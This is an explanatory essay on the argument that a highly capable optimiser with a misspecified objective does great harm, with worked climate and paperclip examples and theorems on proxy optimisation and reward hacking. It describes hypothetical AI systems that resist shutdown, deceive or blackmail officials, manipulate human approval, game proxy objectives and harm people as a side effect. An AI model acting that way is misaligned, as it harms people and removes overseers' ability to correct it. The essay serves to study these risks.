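# The argument from misspecified objectives in highly capable optimisers, and whether it is a prediction

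## The argument in four steps

The argument from misspecified objectives is one of the main arguments for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. It holds that a very capable machine with a subtly wrong objective would do great harm by pursuing that objective well, even if nothing in the machine malfunctions. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe takes only "a highly competent machine combined with humans who have an imperfect ability" to specify what they prefer. He also supplied one of the argument's best-known illustrations, in which a superintelligent climate system restores preindustrial carbon dioxide levels by eliminating people.

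### Objectives, proxies and optimisers

An objective is what people set or train a system to bring about. It is misspecified when it differs from what they want, usually because it leaves something out. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or states of the world that score highest on an objective.

A car's route planner is a small optimiser. Given a hospital as the destination, it might score each stretch of road by the minutes it takes to drive, then search many sequences of turns for the one with the lowest total. Suppose a ring road takes 24 minutes and a short cut past a primary school takes 22. The planner picks the short cut. The driver would gladly have taken two minutes longer to avoid the school gates at a quarter to nine, but the planner's objective doesn't include that preference. Minutes are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the driver wants, which is something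 more like a good journey. The proxy works well on most trips, which is why people use it.

Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model: people define a fixed objective "and the machine does the rest". He finds it in nearly every branch of AI. A planning program gets a cost function and a goal, and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets numerical rewards for its actions and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The same pattern appears well beyond computing, where control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare. Russell traces this approach to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means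 and take the end as given.

Let U be the objective and V be what people want. An optimiser picks the action *a* with the highest U(*a*), and people then live with V(*a*), which the optimiser never calculated. This is a problem only if U and V differ, and how serious it is depends on how far they differ at the chosen action. A stronger search finds actions that nobody had in mind when choosing U.

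The argument concerns machines that optimise for an objective, so it does not cover every machine that fails its owner. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), an article on Russell's research, contrasts two household robots. The first, a robot vacuum cleaner, has no objective of a clean floor. It runs a procedure that its designers expected to work, and will smear a kitten's mess across the living room. The second, a future domestic robot, is an optimiser with a misspecified objective. Told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner in a house with no meat, it might cook the cat.

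The standard model works where people can write the objective down completely. The rules of Go define winning, so a Go program's objective omits nothing that matters on the board. A route planner's objective omits a good deal, but the program can only suggest a route, which the driver can ignore. Russell treats the standard model as a special case, sound when people can state the relevant preferences fully "within the machine's scope of action". He objects to applying it to machines whose scope is the world at large.

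### From Wiener to Russell

The worry about getting what you ask for is much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turn to gold too. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, applied such stories to machines. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it and must therefore remain subject to its makers. Checkers programs were already a counterexample, since after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them, with tactics those people had not foreseen.

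Wiener then considered what such a machine would do with the wrong target. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine would have to learn nuclear war from war games, since real experience would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

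Wiener's account contains roughly half of the modern argument. It includes the incomplete purpose and the failure to intervene, which he attributes to speed and ignorance. A car can hit the wall before the driver's foot reaches the brake, and an apprentice who had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library might drown before he found it. People in Wiener's examples fail to switch the thing off because they do not know in time that they should, not because it resists.

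The other half took shape around 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. He also argued, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had before him, that very different goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help a system achieve almost anything.

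The book contributed to a public dispute that November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, dismissed the fear of a machine takeover as a religious story added to a technical field. He argued that if small killer drones are loose in the streets, it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them, and that we should focus on controlling the drones. Part of the dispute was over what the argument was. Four days later MIRI, a research institute that had long worked on the problem, published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), which remarked that some of the participants had probably not yet had time to read Bostrom.

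*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a contribution to the same debate, is the most quoted short statement of the argument. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), reprinted its core, which makes two points. First, the utility function, the formal statement of the objective, may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its assigned task. Russell then considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will "often" set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution.

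Russell was fairly modest about how much he had shown. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes him as saying that the case needs no proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig in the 1990s ended with an inconclusive section on what would happen if the field succeeded. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The book explains the danger to general readers and then proposes, as a remedy, that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from how people behave. The 2022 essay restates this remedy more briefly.

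### The steps and the conclusion

Russell's texts do not divide the argument in exactly this way, but four claims do the work in them.

1. **Omission.** The stated objective leaves out things people care about.
2. **Extremes.** Strong optimisation pushes what the objective leaves out to extreme values.
3. **Indifference.** The system may know that people would object, and this knowledge does not change what it does.
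4. **Loss of correction.** People cannot stop or repair the system before it does the harm.

*Conclusion:* a very capable optimiser with a misspecified objective does great harm by pursuing that objective well.

Omission is a claim about how well people can write down what they want. Russell argues that once systems leave the laboratory, there is very little chance that anyone can specify human objectives completely and correctly. People care about many things, leave many of them unstated, and don't notice some of them until they are under threat. On its own, the claim is fairly unremarkable. Employment contracts and tax codes also leave things out, and people mostly manage despite the gaps.

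The step about extremes makes the argument more than a commonplace. The claim is that a strong optimiser will not leave the omitted things near their ordinary values, because it will give up any amount of something that has no weight in the objective for the slightest gain in something that does. Without this step, an omission might do little harm, since a planner that ignores scenery will sometimes choose a pretty road by accident. Researchers have since proved versions of the claim, but the results depend heavily on their stated assumptions. Russell wrote "often", which is weaker than "always", and the list above leaves out that qualification.

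The argument depends on indifference, which popular examples tend to blur with ignorance. Conn explains the cooked cat by the robot's failure to understand that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value, which is ignorance that more intelligence ought to cure. A machine capable enough to threaten humanity could presumably predict that its owners would be upset about the cat. So the argument needs a further claim, that the system can accurately predict human distress without the prediction affecting its choices, because its objective attaches no value to that distress. In the standard model this follows almost by definition, since the machine selects actions by their score on U, and facts about V matter only where they affect U. Critics of the argument have forcefully questioned whether the machines that people actually build work like that.

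People can lose the ability to correct a machine in two ways. In the first, which Wiener described, the machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, and the damage is complete before anyone thinks to switch it off. The second involves instrumental subgoals. A machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, and Russell expects such machines to take "preemptive steps". Better monitoring and slower deployment would help a good deal against the first problem, but less against a system that can anticipate the monitoring.

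The conclusion depends on all four steps. If the objective omitted nothing, a more powerful optimiser would just be more useful. If optimisation did not lead to extremes, the omissions would cause the kind of friction people already tolerate from bureaucracies and badly designed software. If the system gave weight to human objections, it could have a misspecified objective and a powerful search and still do no great harm, because it would stop and ask before acting on the gap between its objective and what people want. And if people kept the ability to correct the system, they would repair it after a damaging mistake, as they have with most technology.

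The argument therefore fails if any one step fails, and a defence has to show that all four hold in the same system at the same time. But the steps are connected. Greater capability makes extremes more likely and correction harder, so evidence about one step can bear on others.

### What the argument does not need

The argument does not require the machine to be conscious. In the passage that FHI reprinted, Russell sets aside "spooky emergent consciousness" and locates the concern in "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means expected score on whatever utility function the designer supplied. Much of Lanier's attack was on the idea that computers are a kind of person, which this version of the argument does not rely on. His point about the drones is more relevant, because a decision does no damage until something carries it out. The argument relies on the unstated premise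 that the machine has, or can get, the means to act. In his comment, Russell provides those means by imagining a system connected to the internet and, through it, to most of the world's infrastructure.

The argument also does not require the optimiser to be malicious, so some of the old stories are poor guides. Wiener lists the genie of the *Arabian Nights* among his examples of literal-minded magic, but in his retelling the genie has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees it. The monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale is a better example. A father wishes for £200 without specifying where it should come from. His son then dies in the factory machinery, and the company, while admitting no responsibility, sends the father £200.

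The machine does not have to invent its own goal either, since the fixed objectives, Russell writes, "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". On this account, the drive to stay switched on or to gather resources is only a means to the assigned task, though it may look like the machine's own goal. The argument does assume that the system really pursues its objective, with great skill and across a wide range of situations. That is a substantial assumption about how the system works inside. It is an open question whether a trained system pursues what its training rewarded.

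It also matters that the objective is subtly wrong. A grossly wrong objective is easy to notice. A route planner that maximised driving time, for example, would fail on its first trip, and its makers would quickly fix it. A subtly wrong objective ranks ordinary options much as people would, passes its tests, and departs from what people want only in situations the tests did not cover. The bottle factory's target, for instance, looked like good management as long as the bottles sold. "Subtle" here means that the error is hard to see beforehand; the harm it causes may be large or small.

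The argument can be read as a conditional claim or as a forecast. The conditional claim is that great harm follows if people build a very capable optimiser with a misspecified objective and the other steps are true of it. This leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. The forecast is that this will happen, or probably will. Russell leans towards the forecast when he calls a machine takeover "almost inevitable" under the standard model.

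## The carbon dioxide example and others like it

Russell presented the carbon dioxide example in a *New York Times* article in October 2019, the month *Human Compatible* came out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the article's central question in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*: what if a superintelligent climate control system, given the job of restoring preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero"? Mitchell objects that a machine this capable would also have common sense, so she is disputing whether it would be indifferent to human survival.

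Russell told the story again on BBC Radio 4 while the book was new. In this version, which the journalist Sarah Wells quotes in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, the system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". Russell then adds a rule against killing, so the system persuades people to have fewer children, which also leads to human extinction, but more slowly.

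The printed and radio versions differ in two small but important ways. In print the system is described as believing something, which could be false, while on the radio it looks for the easiest way, so effort matters as well as the result.

### The objective and today's score

Let C(*a*) be the concentration of carbon dioxide, in parts per million (ppm), that results from a plan *a*. The preindustrial level was about 280 ppm, so the system's task is to make this distance as small as possible:

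D(*a*) = |C(*a*) − 280|

The objective U is simply −D. Nothing else about the world enters the formula, including whether anyone is alive to read the gauge.

The carbon dioxide level depends on where and over what period it is measured. *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, gives a mean of 429.12 ppm for July 2026 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Readings there vary with the seasons and peak in May, when NOAA's average reached 432.3 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives a global average of 426.8 ppm for 2025, or 153% of the level in 1750. This global figure is the sensible one to use here, and it is about 147 ppm above the target.

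### Would removing people meet the target?

Removing people ends their emissions, but the objective concerns the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air. Ending emissions doesn't take that carbon dioxide out.

Climate scientists have closely studied what happens when emissions stop, as they would in this example, because they want to know how much warming would follow. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment in 18 climate models. In each, emissions stopped abruptly after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the carbon dioxide concentration had fallen by between 52 and 91 ppm, with a mean of 76.

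Taking the full 76 ppm off today's level gives 351 ppm, which is still 71 ppm above the target. The actual drop would be smaller, because emissions in the models stopped at a much higher concentration, and a bigger excess leaves more for the oceans and plants to take up. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 750 billion tonnes, emissions stopped at about 470 to 520 ppm, and in the larger version the level was higher still.

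Working with the fraction of the excess that remains is safer. *Lifetime of Excess Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (2022), a conference abstract, reports that across carbon-cycle studies this fraction ranges from 55% to 85% a century after emissions stop. With an excess of 147 ppm, that leaves 81 to 125 ppm, and a total concentration of 361 to 405 ppm.

Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, found that about 40% of the peak excess typically remains even after a thousand years. While emissions continue, about half of the emitted carbon stays in the air. Over the following centuries the deep ocean takes up more, until about a fifth of the total is left in the air, which is 40% of the peak excess. For today's excess, that is roughly 59 ppm, or a concentration near 339 ppm. Geological processes could remove the rest, but they take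 many thousands of years.

MacDougall and colleagues held land use at its preindustrial state, so these figures leave out the forest that would spread over abandoned fields and pasture in a world without people. That regrowth would take up more carbon and speed up the fall in carbon dioxide, but it would have to absorb another 81 to 125 ppm for the plan to succeed within a century.

In the radio version, Russell also says the target is meant to get the climate "back into balance". If that means returning to the old temperature, the plan does even worse. Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, compared nine models and found an average temperature change of only −0.11 °C fifty years after emissions stopped, with some models showing slight warming.

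A machine that believes it can restore preindustrial carbon dioxide levels just by removing people is mistaken about the atmosphere. The example therefore fits the argument poorly, because the argument concerns a machine that pursues its objective well. A superintelligence able to kill everyone on Earth should also be able to do the carbon accounting. Russell seems to have chosen the example for its lesson without working through the plan.

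The example can easily be fixed in two ways. One is to change the objective to bringing human emissions to zero, which removing people would achieve completely and at once. The other is to keep the original target and give the machine a way of taking carbon dioxide out of the air, a possibility Solomon and colleagues deliberately left out of their study.

### Which plan scores best

One part per million of carbon dioxide weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the excess comes to more than 1.1 trillion tonnes. A capture system would have to remove more than that, because as the concentration fell, the oceans would release some of what they had absorbed. No existing industry operates near that scale. But the example is about a superintelligence, so we can reasonably assume that it is also good at chemical engineering.

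| Plan | Distance from 280 ppm after 100 years | Cost that the objective ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | More than 147 ppm | Damage from further warming |
| End all emissions at once | 81–125 ppm | Heating, transport and fertiliser, and the lives that depend on them |
| Remove people | 81–125 ppm, less whatever regrowing forest takes up | Everyone |
| Capture the excess | 0 ppm | A great deal of money, energy and land |
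| Capture the excess and remove people | 0 ppm | Everyone |

Under the stated objective, removing people scores better than ending emissions only by the amount of carbon stored in some regrown forest. The example is most effective in this comparison because the score omits the difference people care about, which is whether people still exist.

But both plans score worse than carbon capture. Once capture is available, also removing people gains nothing on this measure, because the distance is already zero. The system would have no reason either to spare people or to kill them, so the example ends in catastrophe only if something else favours killing them.

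One candidate is the time it takes to reach the target. Suppose the system minimises the sum of each year's distance from the target, which is a natural way to write "as soon as possible". Suppose also that capture removes 5 ppm a year and people's emissions put back 2, close to the recent annual rise. With people around, the concentration falls by 3 ppm a year and reaches 280 in 49 years, and the yearly distances add up to about 3,600. Without people, it falls by 5 ppm a year and reaches 280 in just over 29 years, and the total is about 2,160. Removing people cuts the total by 40%, even though capture alone would have reached the target.

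This advantage depends on people continuing to emit carbon dioxide. If they switch to clean energy and emit none, both plans take 29 years and the scores are equal again. A system capable of killing everyone could presumably also build clean energy sources such as wind farms.

Doubt about the future remains. People might start burning coal again or switch off the capture machines, and a system that sums distances over centuries has a reason to guard against both. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* about a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it can always find another check to run and another use for more resources. A bounded target therefore doesn't by itself make a machine stop. This means the carbon dioxide example depends much less on omission and more on loss of correction, because the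 best remaining reason for removing people is that they might interfere.

In the radio version, effort is another way to break the tie. If killing everyone takes less effort than building a trillion-tonne capture industry, a system that counts its own effort may choose to kill, provided the score rewards partial progress enough. Whether killing takes less effort depends on the powers the storyteller gives the system. Eight billion people would resist, and overcoming them would take a lot of effort unless the system could act before they noticed.

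### Adding constraints

Most people who hear the example want to add a rule. Russell himself adds the obvious one, that the system must not kill anybody.

The rule excludes the plan it was written for, but it still permits the persuasion that Russell describes and, read literally, secretly sterilising people. Either method would be slow. If no child were born from tomorrow, the youngest person alive in fifty years would be 50, and many people would have been burning fuel throughout. A system with a fifty-year deadline would therefore gain little from either method, though one with a horizon of several centuries would gain more.

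A system could persuade people in this way without being superintelligent. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, described a smaller case to the magazine Prospect. A company asks a machine to sell more IVF treatment, and the machine learns to encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them need IVF later. Rahwan said the people building such a system "wouldn't even know".

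Suppose the makers add that the system must leave births alone. It could then shut down the oil wells and power stations overnight, and many people would die of cold and hunger. If the rule against killing covers only deaths that the system causes directly, it allows the shutdown. If it covers every death that the system's choices contribute to, it forbids the shutdown but may also forbid leaving the power stations on, since coal smoke kills people too. The makers would have to say how many deaths of which kind to accept in exchange for which benefits, which is much of what they had hoped to avoid specifying.

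A further rule might keep food and energy per person at or above today's level. The system then can't starve anyone, and has to rely on carbon capture and clean power. It may still clear wild forest for plantations of faster-growing trees, or cover every desert and moor with machinery. It may also spend the money meant for schools and hospitals. The poorest people stay poor, because the objective gives no credit for raising food and energy above the minimum.

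If the makers protect wild land and cap the budget, the physical damage shrinks again, but the system may turn to politics. No rule yet stops it from publishing false forecasts, blackmailing ministers or having opponents of the plan locked up, all of which could speed up construction within the budget.

The makers could forbid deception and coercion, and finally require that people approve each major plan. While the other rules describe outcomes, this one leaves the decision to people, who can apply preferences that nobody wrote down. It works only if they understand what they are approving and the system does not manipulate their opinions, so it depends on the ability to correct the system.

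This exercise supports both sides to some extent. Each rule prevents much of the harm. Once the rules require a minimum level of food and energy, the outcome is no longer extinction and resembles what a ruthless development ministry might do, which is bad but familiar. Someone who expects engineers to add the obvious rules can fairly say that the example is horrifying because it leaves them out.

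Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody had to imagine each failure before writing a rule against it, as with the birth rate. A machine that is better than its makers at finding plans will find some that they never imagined, and no rule will cover those. How reassuring the list is then depends on whether any of those plans are lethal.

### The ocean and the cancer cure

*Human Compatible* contains two companion cases. In the first, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst for a very fast reaction between sea and air, which restores the oceans' chemistry. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

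This objective doesn't involve people, even indirectly. In the carbon dioxide example, people are the source of what is being measured, so a worried engineer might think of protecting them. Here they die from a side effect on the oxygen supply, which nobody thought to mention because people don't usually worry about it. This example therefore illustrates omission better and is closer to Russell's abstract point about the variables that an objective leaves out. The general rule against killing would still apply if the system counted the deaths it predicted as well as those it intended.

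The physics is again rough. Russell doesn't name a reaction, and a familiar proposal for making seawater less acidic, adding crushed limestone, uses no oxygen. Losing a quarter of the oxygen also wouldn't suffocate most people. Each breath at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as a breath now does at 2,400 metres, roughly the altitude of Addis Ababa. People in La Paz, already at around 3,600 metres, would be in serious trouble, as would many who are old or ill. A larger loss would make the example work, much as a different target does for the carbon dioxide example.

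In the cancer case, people ask for a cure as quickly as possible. The machine reads the medical literature, comes up with millions of untested compounds, and gives every living person tumours, because testing the compounds on everybody is the fastest way to find out which ones work.

The objective omits consent and suffering, and it also omits the reason people want a cure, which is for fewer people to have cancer. It rewards the discovery without counting the patients. Counting them would rule out the trials, but an objective of having the fewest possible cancer patients would be perfectly met if there were no people, which is the same problem as in the carbon dioxide example. A better objective would have to reward healthy lives and specify which lives, how healthy, and how much else could be sacrificed for them.

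### What the paperclip maker was meant to show

The best-known example of this kind is older than Russell's cases. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its goal leaves out everything except paperclips and sets no target number. Another paperclip therefore always improves the score, and the tie in the carbon dioxide example never arises.

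People usually tell the paperclip story as a warning about careless instructions. A factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, gets them, and regrets not being more specific. Told this way, the story has the same lesson as "The Monkey's Paw", that people should be careful what they ask for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has his own claim to the story, objected to this reading on Twitter in October 2022. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, an online discussion that followed, quotes him as calling the usual lesson "false and not valuable". The participants' most convincing explanation of what he meant was that nobody in his version asks for paperclips. The builders aim at something useful, but their training method communicates it very imprecisely, and the system acquires a different goal that happens to be best satisfied by paperclips. One reply suggested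 "tiny molecular squiggles" as a better image, because they are a more realistic guess at what would score best on an imperfectly learned goal.

Another participant reasonably wondered why Yudkowsky had waited so long to complain if almost everyone had misread a popular metaphor. It is also unclear who thought of the metaphor first. The participants noted that Wikipedia credits Bostrom, while a comment elsewhere cites a message Yudkowsky wrote on 11 March 2003.

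Bostrom's texts do not settle the dispute. The 2003 essay attributes the failure to a big mistake that well-meaning programmers make in designing the goal system, which fits either reading. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine manages a factory and is given the goal of maximising paperclip production. This is much closer to the careless instruction, so it was reasonable for readers to take it that way.

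Some people who replied doubted whether the story was useful. One writer argued that nobody will build a paperclip maximiser, so people who rightly dismiss the story may also dismiss the risk it was supposed to illustrate. Another pointed out that the machine has no primary goal of avoiding harm, obeying people or shutting down on request, and that its designer has in effect left out the off switch.

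The two readings imply different remedies. If the problem is the instruction, better instructions help, and each rule in the carbon dioxide example makes the world somewhat safer. If the problem is the training, the makers could write a flawless objective and still get a machine that pursues something else. Yudkowsky's version does not depend on the makers leaving something out of the objective, so a longer list of rules would not solve the problem unless they could also get the system to adopt the rules as its own.

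## Why optimisation drives what is left out to extremes

Russell's remark about *n* variables, of which the objective depends on only *k*, skips a step. If an objective ignores a variable, that alone gives an optimiser no reason to raise or lower it. A route planner that scores only travel time ignores the car's colour and leaves it unchanged. If the planner also controls the accelerator, it will drive at full speed and burn as much fuel as the engine can take, because each extra litre saves a few seconds and the objective doesn't penalise fuel use.

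The objective omits both fuel and colour, but only fuel goes to an extreme, because the planner can save minutes by using more of it. Russell says that omitted variables "often" go to extremes, but for this to happen they must compete with the counted ones for something limited, such as money, land, energy or attention. In the carbon dioxide example, people compete with the target in this way because they produce emissions.

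### Why objectives stay incomplete

The simplest remedy would be to put everything that matters into the objective. Lawyers and economists have long considered the same remedy for contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example of how hard this is. A seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but this seemingly complete contract leaves out both exceptions.

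Most of the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give for gaps in contracts carry over to machines. People can't think of every contingency, and thinking and drafting take time, so they stop before the contract is complete. Courts can't verify some things that matter, so a clause about them would be useless. The counterpart in AI is a reward that nobody yet knows how to implement. People also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification "is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output.

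Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence still won't drive a digger through it. An optimiser built on the standard model has no such background, so an omission that can be harmless in a contract can be dangerous in its objective.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a contract rewards only part of a job, workers shift their effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems and derives an index meant to predict, before deployment, which qualities a system will neglect. The preprint also argues that the problem gets worse without limit as systems gain tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, each of which might go wrong in its own way, while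 evaluation work grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. But the proof takes this rapid growth in things to check as an axiom, and many pairs of tools may raise no new concern.

### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved theorems close to Russell's remark. They describe the state of the world, *s*, by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is always better. As before, let V(*s*) be how much people like the state and U the objective, here a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. (The paper itself uses U for what people want.)

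A resource constraint, R(*s*) ≤ 0, limits the attributes. R rises whenever any attribute rises, so increasing one uses up resources. Each attribute *i* also has a floor, *b*ᵢ, below which it cannot fall. A robot starts from some initial state and changes the world step by step until U is as high as the constraint allows. People can influence the world only through the robot.

Theorem 1 concerns where the omitted attributes end up. If the process settles at a state *s*\*, then

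*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every attribute *k* that the proxy omits.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute had settled slightly above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher U, so the robot had not finished optimising.

This result states the conditions under which Russell's claim about extremes holds, but it does not yet show any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may even be optimal. People may hardly notice the change if the lowest level that the omitted features can reach is still comfortable.

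Theorem 2 gives the conditions for harm. Take any level of value *v*, however low, and consider the states that are both feasible and worth at least *v* to people:

{*s* : R(*s*) ≤ 0 and V(*s*) ≥ *v*}

Suppose this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every *v*. Then nobody can push the world indefinitely far in any direction without making it either impossible or worse than *v*. It follows that for any such *v*, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its J attributes, and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a number B such that if *b*ₖ is below B, full optimisation leaves people with *v* or less. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *v*, this guarantee of harm fails for some incomplete proxy.

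Compactness excludes cases like that of a household with £100 split between two savings accounts, whose members care only about the total. If they ask a robot to maximise the balance of the first account, it empties the second and then overdraws it as far as the bank allows. The omitted balance falls to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, but the total is still £100 (ignoring interest), because every pound taken from the second account goes into the first. The set of states is not compact, since the balances can move apart without limit while the household becomes no poorer.

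Most things people care about don't replace each other like that. A tenth loaf of bread is worth less than the first, and no amount of bread makes up for having nothing to drink. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂V/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂*s*ᵢ), roughly the value people get from the last unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, the set is compact under some technical conditions.

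### Two worked examples

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, which gives V = 20. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they put only those into the proxy.

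Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so that V is 16. The optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement. At first this raises V, because the platform had too little of both, and V reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are 0, which lowers V to about 14.1.

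That is 29% below the best state and somewhat worse than the start, but hardly a catastrophe. Lowering the floors would not make it one. Because the constraint uses squares, an attribute at −3 uses as much of the resource as an attribute at 3, so pushing diversity below zero uses resources and the optimiser stops at 0. Strictly, the example does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, which needs a constraint under which lowering an attribute always frees resources, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them.

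Suppose instead that people badly need every attribute. Let V be the sum of the natural logarithms of the four attributes, and let the attributes themselves add up to at most 4. V reaches its maximum of 0 when each attribute equals 1. Each time an attribute is halved, V drops by the same amount, however little of the attribute is left, so V falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero. The proxy U is the sum of the logarithms of only two of the attributes.

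| Floor on each attribute | Each counted attribute | U | V | As bad as cutting all four attributes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | −0.6 | 87% of an equal share |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.28 | −3.3 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.376 | −7.8 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 1.999 | 1.385 | −12.4 | 4% |

When the floor drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the optimiser's score rises by 0.009 and people's score falls by about 4.6. This example meets the conditions of Theorem 2 when the attributes are measured by their logarithms, and V has no lower limit as the floors fall.

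Omitting two attributes out of four is therefore a nuisance in one case and a disaster in the other, depending on how far the omitted things can fall and how badly people need them. In the carbon dioxide example, the number of living people can fall to zero, and nothing else makes up for it. The rule that kept food and energy at or above today's level prevented extinction by raising a floor. The theorems don't establish which real omissions have a low floor. That depends on what the machine can do and on the laws, rivals and physical limits that constrain it.

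The result also depends on the starting point. A platform that began with all four attributes at 3 would have V = 12, and the same one-sided optimisation would raise V to 14.1. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to theories that compare a machine only with the best possible one, since a machine can fall well short of the best and still be worth having. They measure harm from a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the machine.

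They also use a scale of severity, because a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. The far end of the scale is orthogonal value, the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a map filled with random blocks where a city had been. A machine's performance is catastrophic to degree η if value falls from the baseline by at least a fraction η of the distance to orthogonal value. In their toy example the baseline is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so a machine that leaves people with 3.9, half the baseline, is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A malicious machine could do worse than orthogonal value by building the city its owner would most hate.

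### When any improvement on a proxy is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimises until it can do no better. Real training usually stops somewhere short of that, at a policy nobody can predict. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore asked when people could let a system improve its proxy score by any amount and by any route without making things worse. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

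U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is a loss. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where people value each clean room at 1. If the robot gets credit only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which people value more. If it gets credit for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to people. In this example, the designers can safely omit rooms as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room they include.

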